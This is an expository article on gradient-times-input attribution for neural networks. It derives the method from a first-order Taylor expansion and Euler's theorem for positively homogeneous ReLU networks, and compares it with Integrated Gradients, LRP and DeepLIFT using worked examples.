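# Gradient times input as a first-order Taylor expansion: positively homogeneous networks and the choice of root point

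## What are gradient times input, a first-order Taylor expansion and a root point?

Gradient times input is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. For an image classifier's "boat" score, it gives each pixel value a number, positive if that value counts toward the score and negative if it counts against it. The number for input feature i is its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it, x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at one point plus the slope there times the distance moved. If doubling a network's input doubles its output, and the point is chosen suitably, the expansion gives each feature the same number as gradient times input, and these numbers add up to the output.

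An *attribution score* is the number that an explanation method gives to one input feature as its share of the output. Many authors call it "relevance" or "contribution", as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues note in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Each score is for one chosen output, so a classifier with a thousand classes has a separate explanation for each of its thousand outputs.

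The *gradient* of f at an input x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂x_1, …, ∂f/∂x_d. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as one feature increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm for training networks, computes this list in one backward pass, so gradient times input takes little compute.

Gradient times input is easy to justify for a linear model. If f(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d, the derivative with respect to x_i is w_i, so the score w_i x_i is feature i's contribution to the sum. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe that practitioners regularly inspect these products when debugging linear models. Sundararajan et al. regard gradient times feature value as a reasonable starting point for deep networks too, because the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients. How well the analogy holds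 depends on how close the network is to linear.

### Networks that are linear in pieces

Each layer of a ReLU network forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, the *bias*, to each sum. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. This is the only nonlinear step in the network. For a given input, each ReLU multiplies its argument by one if the neuron is active and by zero if it is not, so the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

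*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The network computes max(−x_2, min(0, −x_1)). At the input (1, 2), the first layer forms the sums 1, 2 and −2, and the ReLUs turn these into 1, 2 and 0. The second layer forms 1, 2 and 0, which its ReLUs do not change, and the output is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. The same neurons are active at every input with x_2 > x_1 > 0, where the network computes −x_1. Elsewhere it computes −x_2 or 0.

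At (1, 2), the gradient is (−1, 0). Gradient times input gives the first feature −1 and the second feature 0, and the two scores add up to the output.

A *linear region* is a connected set of inputs on which a ReLU network has the same gradient. The small network has three, all wedges that meet at the origin. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman identify six non-equivalent definitions of the term in the literature, and by their count this network has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition. The figure of seven comes from counting patterns of active neurons, since several patterns can produce the same function. The Taylor argument needs only the shared gradient and the connectedness. Together they guarantee that any two points in a region lie on the same flat piece of the function, so linear extrapolation from one to the other is exact.

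How far one can extrapolate before the gradient changes depends on the size of the regions in which the network is linear. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes how these regions arise. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space in two along a flat boundary, and later layers cut the pieces again. The number of regions can in principle grow exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer in fully connected networks that they trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The number of regions along a line through input space stayed within a small factor of the number of neurons. The regions were still narrow. The average distance from a sample point to the nearest boundary was roughly 0.4 to 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, or at most about 0.0075 for 200 neurons. Those networks had biases, so their regions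 need not be wedges like the ones in the small example.

### The expansion and its root point

Take a differentiable function f, an input x, and some other point x̃. The first-order Taylor expansion of f around x̃ is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i) + remainder.

The expansion has three parts. The first, f(x̃), is the output at the expansion point. The second is a sum with one *first-order term* per feature, which is the slope at x̃ times the difference between the feature's values at the input and at x̃. The third, the *remainder*, is the error of this linear estimate, and for a smooth function it consists of the second-order and higher terms.

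The first-order sum has one term per feature, and Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, read these terms as attribution scores. The scores account for all of f(x) only when f(x̃) and the remainder are both zero. The value f(x̃) belongs to no particular feature. It can be removed by expanding around a *root point*, which is a point where the output is zero. The remainder is harder to deal with because most higher-order terms involve several features at once, and there is no unique way to split them. If f(x̃) = 0 and the remainder is small, the first-order terms account for nearly all of f(x).

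*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) considers classifiers whose output is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent. At a root the output is zero, so the classifier is most uncertain there, and the scores explain what moved it away from that state. Bach, Binder and colleagues want the root to be close to x so that the remainder is small. For a photograph of a building, Montavon, Bach and colleagues describe the root as the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged.

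The small network shows that an output of zero is not enough to make a point useful for the expansion. Its output at (−1, 2) is 0, so this is a root point. But the point lies in the region where the network computes 0 everywhere, so the gradient and both first-order terms are zero, and the entire output of −1 at (1, 2) is in the remainder. At (0.01, 0.02), the output is −0.01, which is not quite a root, and the gradient is (−1, 0). Expanding around this point gives first-order terms of −0.99 and 0, and the remainder is exactly zero.

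*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the common shorthand that, with ReLU activations, the first-order term suffices because the higher-order terms become zero. This is safe when x and x̃ share a linear region. At (−1, 2) the higher derivatives are all zero, but the expansion around that point misses everything, because what it misses comes from the kink between two regions, which doesn't affect the derivatives there.

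### What would change the output, and what makes it up

*Sensitivity analysis* uses the gradient without multiplying it by the input. It scores each feature by the size of its derivative, usually the square or the absolute value. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes it from decomposition, which divides the output itself among the features. In its example of a car detector, sensitivity analysis shows what would make the image more or less of a car, while decomposition shows what makes it a car. The squared derivatives sum to the squared length of the gradient rather than to the output. This sum measures how steep the function is at x, and it can be large where the output is small.

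For f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 and the input (0, 5), sensitivity analysis with squared derivatives gives the two features scores of 9 and 1, as it would at any other input. The decomposition gives them 0 and 5. The first feature would affect the output strongly if it were present, but it is absent, so the output of 5 comes entirely from the second.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) draws the same contrast for linear classifiers and then shows it on a photograph of a scooter. Pixels of empty street get high sensitivity because putting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the scooter score, even though the empty street itself is not evidence of a scooter.

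Gradient times input uses the derivative at x, as sensitivity analysis does, but its users want to read the scores as a decomposition. Bach, Binder and colleagues gave a good reason to doubt that this could work. They argued that, in general, f(x) has no direct relationship to the derivatives at x, and that the gradient at x may point toward a local optimum where the output still has the same sign, rather than toward a nearby root. They therefore took derivatives at the root point instead. Their objection is right for functions in general, but it doesn't apply to networks whose output scales with their input, because scaling directly relates f(x) to the gradient at x.

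Attribution scores satisfy *completeness* when they add up to the output f(x). Some methods measure from a reference input x′, the *baseline*, in which case the scores must add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan treat completeness as a sanity check that a method leaves nothing out. They think it matters most when people use the network's output as a number and not only to pick the top label, for instance when a model sets an insurance premium from credit data. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". A score of −2 then means a decrease of two units in the output, whereas a squared derivative is not measured in units of the output. In work on layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass the output back through the network layer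 by layer, completeness is called conservation.

Completeness requires the pixels' attributions to sum to f(x), but it doesn't determine how f(x) is divided among them. Montavon, Bach and colleagues point out that giving every pixel an equal share would satisfy it.

### Where the two ideas came from

Taylor decomposition originated in econometrics. Economists use the Oaxaca decomposition to split a gap between two groups, such as a difference in average wages, into a part associated with the groups' different characteristics and a part that is not. The standard method assumes a linear model. In *The Taylor Decomposition*, Bazen and Joutard (2013) showed that it is a first-order Taylor expansion and used this to extend it to nonlinear models such as the probit, a common model of yes-or-no outcomes. They warned that nonlinear models always leave a remainder unless one defines the decomposition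 so that there is none. A later version, *An Oaxaca decomposition for nonlinear models* by Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou, started instead from the mean value theorem, which guarantees a point between the two inputs where the gradient makes the first-order formula exact.

In image analysis, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, expanded a class score to first order around the image itself. They displayed only the magnitude of the derivative at each pixel, which they called a saliency map. They did not multiply the gradient by the image, although Montavon, Bach and colleagues later credited them with doing so. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, correctly report that the 2013 paper describes a Taylor series and then computes with partial derivatives at the image. Bach, Binder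 and colleagues used the full first-order term in 2015, moving the expansion point to a root x̃ and multiplying the derivative by x − x̃.

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found that saliency maps improved substantially when they multiplied the gradient by the input. They used gradient times input mainly as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT, but also interpreted it as a first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero. That expansion starts from x and extrapolates to zero, so it involves no root point, and the products together estimate f(x) − f(0).

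Montavon, Samek and Müller connected the two lines of work in their 2017 tutorial. They consider piecewise linear functions with f(tx) = t f(x) for every t ≥ 0, such as deep ReLU networks without biases. They state that, for these functions, one can always find a root point in the same linear region as x by shrinking x toward zero. The higher-order terms are then zero, and the first-order terms reduce to x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

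## Why are the two equal when the output scales with the input?

The 2017 tutorial states this result in a few lines. The proof is short too, and it needs only one property of the network: multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A function with f(tx) = t f(x) for every t > 0 is *positively homogeneous*. (If the output scales by t^k instead, the same steps give scores that add up to k times the output.)

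A function with two neurons is enough to follow every step:

f(x_1, x_2) = max(0, 2x_1 − x_2) + max(0, −x_1 + 2x_2).

At the input (3, 2) the neurons give 4 and 1, so the output is 5. Doubling the input to (6, 4) gives 8 and 2, so the output doubles to 10. The scaling factor has to be positive, because multiplying the input by −1 gives (−3, −2), where both neurons are inactive and the output is 0 rather than −5.

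### Which networks scale with their input

A network that applies its layers in sequence is positively homogeneous if each layer is, so the layers can be checked one at a time. For two layers g and h, if g(tx) = t g(x) and h(tz) = t h(z), then h(g(tx)) = h(t g(x)) = t h(g(x)).

A linear layer without a bias multiplies its input by a matrix W, so W(tx) = tWx. Convolutions and average pooling are also multiplications by a matrix. A ReLU also scales with its input, because tz has the same sign as z when t is positive, so max(0, tz) = t max(0, z). The same reasoning applies to the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each patch of its input. Multiplying every value by a positive t doesn't change which one is largest, so the output is also multiplied by t. A skip connection adds a layer's input to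 its output, and if the layer g scales with its input, then tx + g(tx) = t(x + g(x)).

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove these cases in a more general form in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. The activation can have any slope on either side of zero, as long as its only kink is at zero. A piecewise linear activation that clips values at 6 doesn't qualify, because doubling its input from 4 to 8 raises its output only from 4 to 6. Pooling can be linear, or it can pick a value by rank, such as the largest or the smallest. Removing the bias from every layer therefore makes the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and a variant of ResNet positively homogeneous. The output f has to be the raw class score. Hesse and colleagues count the softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, as part of the training loss rather than the network.

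They also tested the property on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Multiplying an image by a number below one lowers its contrast. As the contrast fell, the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply, but the accuracy of an AlexNet without biases stayed the same. Without biases, scaling the image multiplies all the class scores by the same factor, so the highest score stays highest.

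### The gradient is constant along a ray

The points tx with t > 0 form a ray from the origin through x. To compare the gradients at two points of the ray, differentiate both sides of f(tx) = t f(x) with respect to x_i. By the chain rule, the left side gives t · ∂f/∂x_i(tx). The right side gives t · ∂f/∂x_i(x). Dividing by t leaves

∇f(tx) = ∇f(x).

In the two-neuron example, both neurons are active at (3, 2), and the gradient is (2, −1) + (−1, 2) = (1, 1). The gradient is also (1, 1) at (0.3, 0.2) and (300, 200).

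This step assumes that the gradient exists at both points. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that it exists at tx exactly when it exists at x. They study how the output depends on the weights during training, but the proof works for any function whose output scales with its input. So kinks also lie along rays from the origin. In the example, they lie on the lines x_2 = 2x_1 and x_1 = 2x_2, both through the origin.

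The gradient is constant along each ray from the origin, so a linear region that contains x contains the whole ray through x. This is why the small network without biases had wedge-shaped regions that meet at the origin.

Gradient times input also scales with the input. At tx, feature i has the value tx_i and the same derivative as at x, so its score is t times the score at x. Hesse and colleagues showed this by multiplying a photograph of a reflex camera by 0.3. The pattern of scores stayed the same apart from the scale for the AlexNet without biases, but changed visibly for the ordinary AlexNet.

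### Expanding near zero

If the expansion point is εx, where ε is between 0 and 1, the scaling property determines each of the three parts of the Taylor formula.

The output at the expansion point is f(εx) = ε f(x). For the first-order terms, the gradient at εx is the same as at x, and the difference between the two points in feature i is x_i − εx_i = (1 − ε)x_i. The score of feature i is therefore (1 − ε)x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x). The remainder is zero for a ReLU network, because εx and x lie on one ray and hence in one linear region. Altogether,

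f(x) = ε f(x) + (1 − ε) Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x).

The table below lists the parts for the example at (3, 2), where the output is 5. The row for ε = 0 uses the gradient that common software returns at the origin.

| ε | Expansion point | Output there | Gradient there | First-order terms | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | (1, 1) | 1.5 and 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 2.7 and 1.8 | 0 |
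| 0.01 | (0.03, 0.02) | 0.05 | (1, 1) | 2.97 and 1.98 | 0 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 5 |

As ε approaches zero, so does the output at the expansion point, and the scores approach 3 and 2. In general, each score approaches x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, which is gradient times input. Montavon and colleagues make this argument in the tutorial.

The limit is needed to make the expansion point a root, but the sum doesn't depend on it. Subtracting ε f(x) from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε gives, for any ε between 0 and 1,

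Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x) = f(x).

The two are equal by *Euler's theorem* for positively homogeneous functions. Increasing ε reduces every score by the same fraction and leaves that fraction of the output unassigned. The proportions between features stay the same. For example, reducing scores of 3 and 2 by a tenth gives 2.7 and 1.8, which have the same ratio.

A feature's score can be the sum of positive and negative contributions that partly cancel. In the example, the first feature contributes 2 · 3 = 6 through the first neuron and −1 · 3 = −3 through the second, so its score is 3. The second feature contributes −2 and 4, so its score is 2.

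### Other ways to reach the same sum

The shortest proof of Euler's theorem uses no expansion point. Lyu and Li differentiate the scaling rule f(tx) = t f(x) with respect to t instead of x. The left side gives Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(tx), and the right side gives f(x). Setting t = 1 gives Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x) = f(x).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use a Taylor expansion in the opposite direction, taking a tiny step outward from x to (1 + ε)x. The output grows by ε f(x) according to the scaling rule and by ε Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x) according to the first-order expansion, so the two must be equal. This establishes completeness for ReLU networks without biases. Unlike the expansion near zero, however, it has no root point, so it doesn't justify reading a single score as a share of the output measured from a point where the output is zero.

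For ReLU networks, the identity also follows directly from the computation. The lecture notes *Clarke differential* by Du and Rangarajan (2022) start from the fact that a ReLU's output equals its input times its slope. A network with two hidden layers is then a product of matrices, f(x) = W_3 A_2 W_2 A_1 W_1 x, where A_1 and A_2 are diagonal and hold the slopes. Everything to the left of x is the gradient, so multiplying it by x gives the output. Du and Rangarajan use this product to derive a related fact about training. For any layer, multiplying each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight and adding the results also gives f(x).

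*Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions* (Gowda, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) uses Euler's theorem to show that the tangent planes of a convex function of this kind all pass through the origin. The tangent at x has height f(x) + ∇f(x) · (y − x) above a point y, which equals ∇f(x) · y because ∇f(x) · x = f(x). This calculation holds without convexity wherever the gradient exists. At y = 0 the tangent has height zero, which is the true value of f there. Shrikumar and colleagues read gradient times input as an estimate of how much the output would change if the whole input became zero, so their estimate is exact for these networks.

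The theorem is easy to check by hand for one of the functions that Gowda and colleagues study. This function takes a query vector x, computes its inner product with every vector in a database, and returns the largest. When only one vector gives the largest inner product, a small enough change in x doesn't change which vector that is, so the gradient is that vector. Multiplying the gradient by x, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives back the largest inner product. Gowda and colleagues train a network to output a gradient directly, then use the theorem to recover the function's value by multiplying that gradient by the input in the same way.

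A classifier has one such sum for each class. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, arranges the gradient-times-input scores in a matrix with one row per class and an extra column for the effect of biases. At almost every input of a ReLU network, each row adds up exactly to the network's output for that class, and without biases the extra column is zero. Armenta also proves that the matrix at an input x depends on the weights only through the function the network computes near x, so two networks with different weights or architectures get the same scores at x if they compute the same function near x and neither has a neuron at its kink there. Dividing the scores by the input values recovers the gradient, except where an input value is zero, because the score there is zero whatever the gradient.

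### Why the root is near zero and not at zero

A positively homogeneous function is zero at the origin, because f(0) = f(2 · 0) = 2f(0). The origin is thus an exact root, while εx is only an approximate root, with an output of ε f(x). Expanding around the origin would seem simpler.

The gradient doesn't exist at the origin unless f is linear, because every linear region reaches the origin and each has its own gradient. In the example, points arbitrarily close to the origin have the gradients (1, 1), (2, −1), (−1, 2) or (0, 0), depending on the direction. Approaching along the ray through x selects the gradient at x. Montavon and colleagues write the root point as the limit of εx, which is the origin. Their argument holds only if the limit applies to the scores, which are 2.7 and 1.8, then 2.97 and 1.98, and so on. An expansion at the origin can't replace that limit.

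Software still returns a gradient at the origin. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin et al., 2021) reports that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. PyTorch's documentation gives a rule that leads to this choice. At a kink in a convex function, the library uses the smallest of the slopes that keep a line through the kink from rising above the function, and for a ReLU these slopes run from 0 to 1.

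An all-zero input to a network without biases puts every ReLU at its kink, where the library uses a slope of 0. The library therefore returns a zero gradient for every feature, except where skip connections carry the input past all the ReLUs. In the two-neuron example, the expansion at the origin gives both features a score of 0 and leaves the whole output of 5 in the remainder.

The gradient is the same all along the ray, so one backward pass at x gives the gradient at every εx, without a separate computation at a tiny input.

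### Inputs that lie on a kink

The derivation assumes that the gradient exists at x. It does not exist at the input (1, 2), where the first neuron of the example has the sum 2 · 1 − 2 = 0 and the second has 3. The output there is 3, but the gradient is (1, 1) on one side of this point and (−1, 2) on the other.

The usual substitute is the set of *Clarke subgradients*, which contains every limit of gradients at points approaching x and all weighted averages of those limits. Du and Rangarajan compute this set for a single ReLU at zero. The slope is 0 when approaching from below and 1 when approaching from above, so the set contains every number from 0 to 1. At (1, 2), the Clarke subgradients of the example are the vectors on the line segment from (1, 1) to (−1, 2).

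With (1, 1), the scores are 1 and 2. With (−1, 2), they are −1 and 4. Halfway between, they are 0 and 3. Every choice gives a sum of 3, but the first feature's score can be positive, negative or zero.

Euler's theorem holds for every Clarke subgradient. It holds at nearby points where the gradient exists and, because f is continuous, still holds in the limit as those points approach x. Any average of vectors that satisfy the equation also satisfies it. The published versions make different assumptions. Lyu and Li require that f obeys a form of the chain rule, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) confirms that the extension covers ReLU networks. The lemma in Du and Rangarajan's notes assumes only that the function is not infinitely steep anywhere, which is all the limit argument needs. For convex functions, such as the two-neuron example, *Strategic Classification from Revealed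 Preferences* (2017) gives a separate proof and notes that the sum is the same for every subgradient.

Backpropagation doesn't always return a Clarke subgradient, though. The function max(0, x_1 − x_2) − max(0, x_2 − x_1) equals x_1 − x_2, so its gradient is (1, −1) everywhere. At (1, 1), both ReLUs receive an input of 0, where PyTorch sets their slopes to 0. The computed gradient is therefore (0, 0), and the scores are 0 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. Both pairs of scores add up to the correct output of 0.

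In *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) argue that backpropagation satisfies Euler's theorem whichever slope it uses at zero. They state this for derivatives with respect to the weights, but the matrix product gives the same result for derivatives with respect to the input. A ReLU with an argument of zero outputs zero, and zero times any slope is zero, so the matrix product still equals f(x). A correct sum is therefore not evidence that the software computed the correct gradient.

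In exact arithmetic, a randomly chosen input almost surely avoids the kinks, because the inputs that lie on them have zero volume. Rounding on a computer makes exact zeros more common. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, ran each over MNIST, and checked whether changing the slope at the kink from 0 to 1 changed any of the gradients used in training. It did for all 1,000 sets in 16-bit precision, for 40% in the default 32-bit precision, and for none in 64-bit precision. These figures overstate the risk for a single explanation, because a set of weights counted as affected if the gradient changed for even one batch of images in the dataset.

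Images with plain black areas are a more common source of exact zeros. If black is coded as 0 and there are no biases, a first-layer neuron whose inputs all lie in a black area has a sum of exactly zero. The slope chosen at zero can change the gradient at the black pixels but not their scores, because each score is the gradient times a pixel value of 0.

### Smooth functions that scale

Piecewise linearity made the remainder zero in the expansion near the origin. Euler's theorem doesn't require piecewise linearity, as the proof by differentiating with respect to t shows. For example, the length of a vector, ||x||, is positively homogeneous but not piecewise linear. At (3, 4), the length is 5 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so gradient times input gives 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5.

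A curved function has second-order terms, so these must cancel. They involve the *Hessian* H, the table of second derivatives. The gradient is constant along the ray, so differentiating ∇f(tx) = ∇f(x) with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

H(x) x = 0.

The individual second-order terms need not be zero. Expanding ||x|| around half the input, (1.5, 2), gives second-order terms of 0.288 for each feature alone and −0.576 for the two together, which sum to zero. The terms of each higher order also cancel, because f(tx) = t f(x) is linear in t, however curved f is in other directions.

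The three terms grow as the expansion point approaches the origin, but they still cancel. For ε = 0.01 they are about 56, 56 and −113. Assigning the first two to their features and dropping the joint term would give absurd scores. Splitting the joint term equally between the two features makes each feature's second-order share exactly zero, so the scores stay at gradient times input. The same holds for any number of features, because H(x) x = 0 holds row by row.

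Piecewise linearity makes the gradient's predictions exact throughout the region around the input, while scaling alone guarantees this only along the ray through it. In the two-neuron example, the gradient at (3, 2) correctly predicts that moving to (3, 2.5), in the same region, raises the output from 5 to 5.5. For the length function, the gradient at (3, 4) gives exact predictions only along the ray. It predicts a length of 5.4 at (3, 4.5), where the true length is about 5.408.

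## Which other explanation methods give the same scores on such networks?

On a positively homogeneous ReLU network, at least three other methods give every feature the score x_i · ∂f/∂x_i: Integrated Gradients, the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and one form of DeepLIFT. This holds provided that any reference input is all zeros. The methods were developed from different ideas, and their scores differ on other kinds of network.

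### Integrated Gradients

The gradient at the input can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. With an all-zero baseline, the score of feature i is

IG_i = x_i · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(αx) dα.

The points αx lie on the ray from the origin through x. If f is positively homogeneous, ∂f/∂x_i is the same at all of them except the origin, so its average equals its value at x, and the score is x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x). The gradient doesn't exist at α = 0, but a single point doesn't affect an integral. Hesse and colleagues make this precise by starting the integral at a small positive number and letting it go to zero.

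Their proof also covers functions that are positively homogeneous of degree k, for any k of at least 1. In that case the derivative at αx is α^(k−1) times the derivative at x. The integral of α^(k−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so

IG_i = (1/k) · x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x).

The product x_1x_2, for example, has degree 2. At (3, 2) the output is 6 and the gradient is (2, 3), so gradient times input gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output. Integrated Gradients gives 3 and 3.

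The same factor of one half is useful in language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace which neurons of Llama 3.1 8B contribute to an output. Some layers of this model multiply two quantities that both depend on the layer's input. Halving the gradient through each product keeps the scores complete if other nonlinear factors are treated as constants.

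For most networks, software has to approximate the integral by computing the gradient at many points, typically 20 to 300 according to Hesse and colleagues. On a positively homogeneous network of degree 1, a single point is enough. Extra points don't change the scores unless one of them is the origin, where common software returns a zero gradient. An equal-weight average over 20 points, including the origin, would reduce scores of 3 and 2 to 2.85 and 1.9.

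Hesse and colleagues wanted explanations fast enough to compute at every training step, so that a developer could penalise a network for relying on the wrong features. They cite a report that using Integrated Gradients this way made training thirty times slower. In a network without biases, one backward pass gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the output f(x) as the score of the output neuron. It then works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it. Under the basic rule, LRP-0, each of them gets a share proportional to its contribution to the weighted sum. If neuron i has activation a_i and its connection to neuron j has weight w_ij, it contributes a_i w_ij, and its score is

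R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j,

where z_j is the sum of all the contributions to neuron j.

In the two-neuron example, max(0, 2x_1 − x_2) + max(0, −x_1 + 2x_2), the neurons have activations 4 and 1 at the input (3, 2), so the output of 5 divides into scores of 4 and 1. The first neuron's sum is 6 − 2, so its score divides into 6 for the first feature and −2 for the second. The second neuron's sum is −3 + 4, so its score divides into −3 and 4. The totals for the two features are 3 and 2, the same as gradient times input.

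No derivative appears in the rule, but each step repeats the chain rule. Suppose that every neuron j in some layer has the score R_j = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j, its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. Substituting this into the LRP-0 rule gives

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · ∂f/∂a_j.

For a ReLU, a_j / z_j is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, which is also the ReLU's slope. The sum is then the chain rule's formula for ∂f/∂a_i, so R_i = a_i · ∂f/∂a_i in the layer below. The supposition is true at the output, where the score is f(x) and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1, so it is true in every layer down to the input. The same holds for max pooling, because LRP gives the whole score to the largest value in the patch, which is the only one with a nonzero derivative.

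Shrikumar and colleagues published this equivalence in 2016. It is useful in practice because LRP-0 divides by z_j and becomes unstable when z_j is close to zero. Implementations usually add a small number to the denominator, which slightly changes the scores. In the product of two successive layers, the activation in one denominator cancels the same activation in the next numerator, so gradient times input gives the exact LRP-0 scores without the divisions.

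Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions. For an activation σ, LRP-0 is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio σ(z)/z replaces the slope σ′(z) at each neuron. The ratio equals the slope when z · σ′(z) = σ(z), which is Euler's theorem for a single neuron. The ReLU and the leaky ReLU satisfy this equation, but tanh does not. At z = 2, the slope of tanh is about 0.07 and the ratio is about 0.48.

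Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, also derive LRP-0. They treat the scores as a flow that runs back through the network without loss, and find that LRP-0 is the flow whose division at each neuron best matches the neuron's incoming contributions, as measured by a form of relative entropy. They confirm that LRP-0 equals gradient times input on networks of ReLU and max-pooling units, but not on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier with a smooth activation function.

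Because of this equivalence, LRP-0 scores jump wherever the gradient jumps, which happens when a neuron switches on or off. On the image classifier VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 scores by 1.5%, compared with at most 0.11% for the other rules they tested.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT explains the difference between a network's output and its output at a reference input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives two rules for nonlinear steps, Rescale and RevealCancel. The Rescale rule replaces the slope of a neuron's activation function σ with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input, (σ(z) − σ(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰), where z is the neuron's summed input and z⁰ is that sum at the reference.

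Every neuron's sum and activation at the reference are zero if the reference is all zeros, the network has no biases, and σ(0) = 0. The ratio in DeepLIFT's Rescale rule then becomes σ(z)/z, the same as in LRP-0. Ancona and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT and LRP-0 agree under these conditions, even for tanh. If the activation is a ReLU, both also equal gradient times input.

The condition σ(0) = 0 excludes the sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01, the LRP-0 ratio for a sigmoid is about 50, while the Rescale ratio is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP produced no meaningful explanations for networks with sigmoids, and they suspect that these very large ratios are the cause.

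The RevealCancel rule can disagree with gradient times input even on a ReLU network without biases. It treats a neuron's positive and negative contributions separately, and averages the effect of adding each one before and after the other. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that computes the smaller of two inputs as x_1 − max(0, x_1 − x_2). At (3, 2), a small change in the first input has no effect on the output, so gradient times input assigns the entire output of 2 to the second input. RevealCancel assigns 1 to each input.

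They designed RevealCancel to approximate the *Shapley value* from game theory. To compute it here, one switches the features from zero to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. In both examples below, RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values.

| Method, with zero as the reference | Two-neuron example at (3, 2), output 5 | Smaller of two inputs at (3, 2), output 2 |
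|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| LRP-0 | 3 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 3 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 3.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 |

All six methods are complete on both networks. The first four agree because they reduce to the gradient along the ray through x. The Shapley value also depends on the output at (3, 0) and (0, 2), which are not on that ray.

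### Completeness is not limited to linear models

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that gradient times input is complete only when the model is linear. The two-neuron example is a counterexample. Its output is 5 at (3, 2) and 0 at (−3, −2), so it is not linear, yet its scores add up to the output wherever the gradient exists. Their claim also conflicts with two others in the survey, that LRP is complete and that it reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases.

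The correct condition for a continuous function is that gradient times input is complete at every input with a gradient exactly when the function is positively homogeneous. Euler's theorem gives one half of this. For the other half, differentiate f(tx)/t with respect to t:

d/dt [f(tx)/t] = [Σ_i tx_i · ∂f/∂x_i(tx) − f(tx)] / t².

If the scores at tx add up to f(tx), the numerator is zero, so f(tx)/t doesn't change with t. It therefore equals its value at t = 1, which is f(x), and so f(tx) = t f(x).

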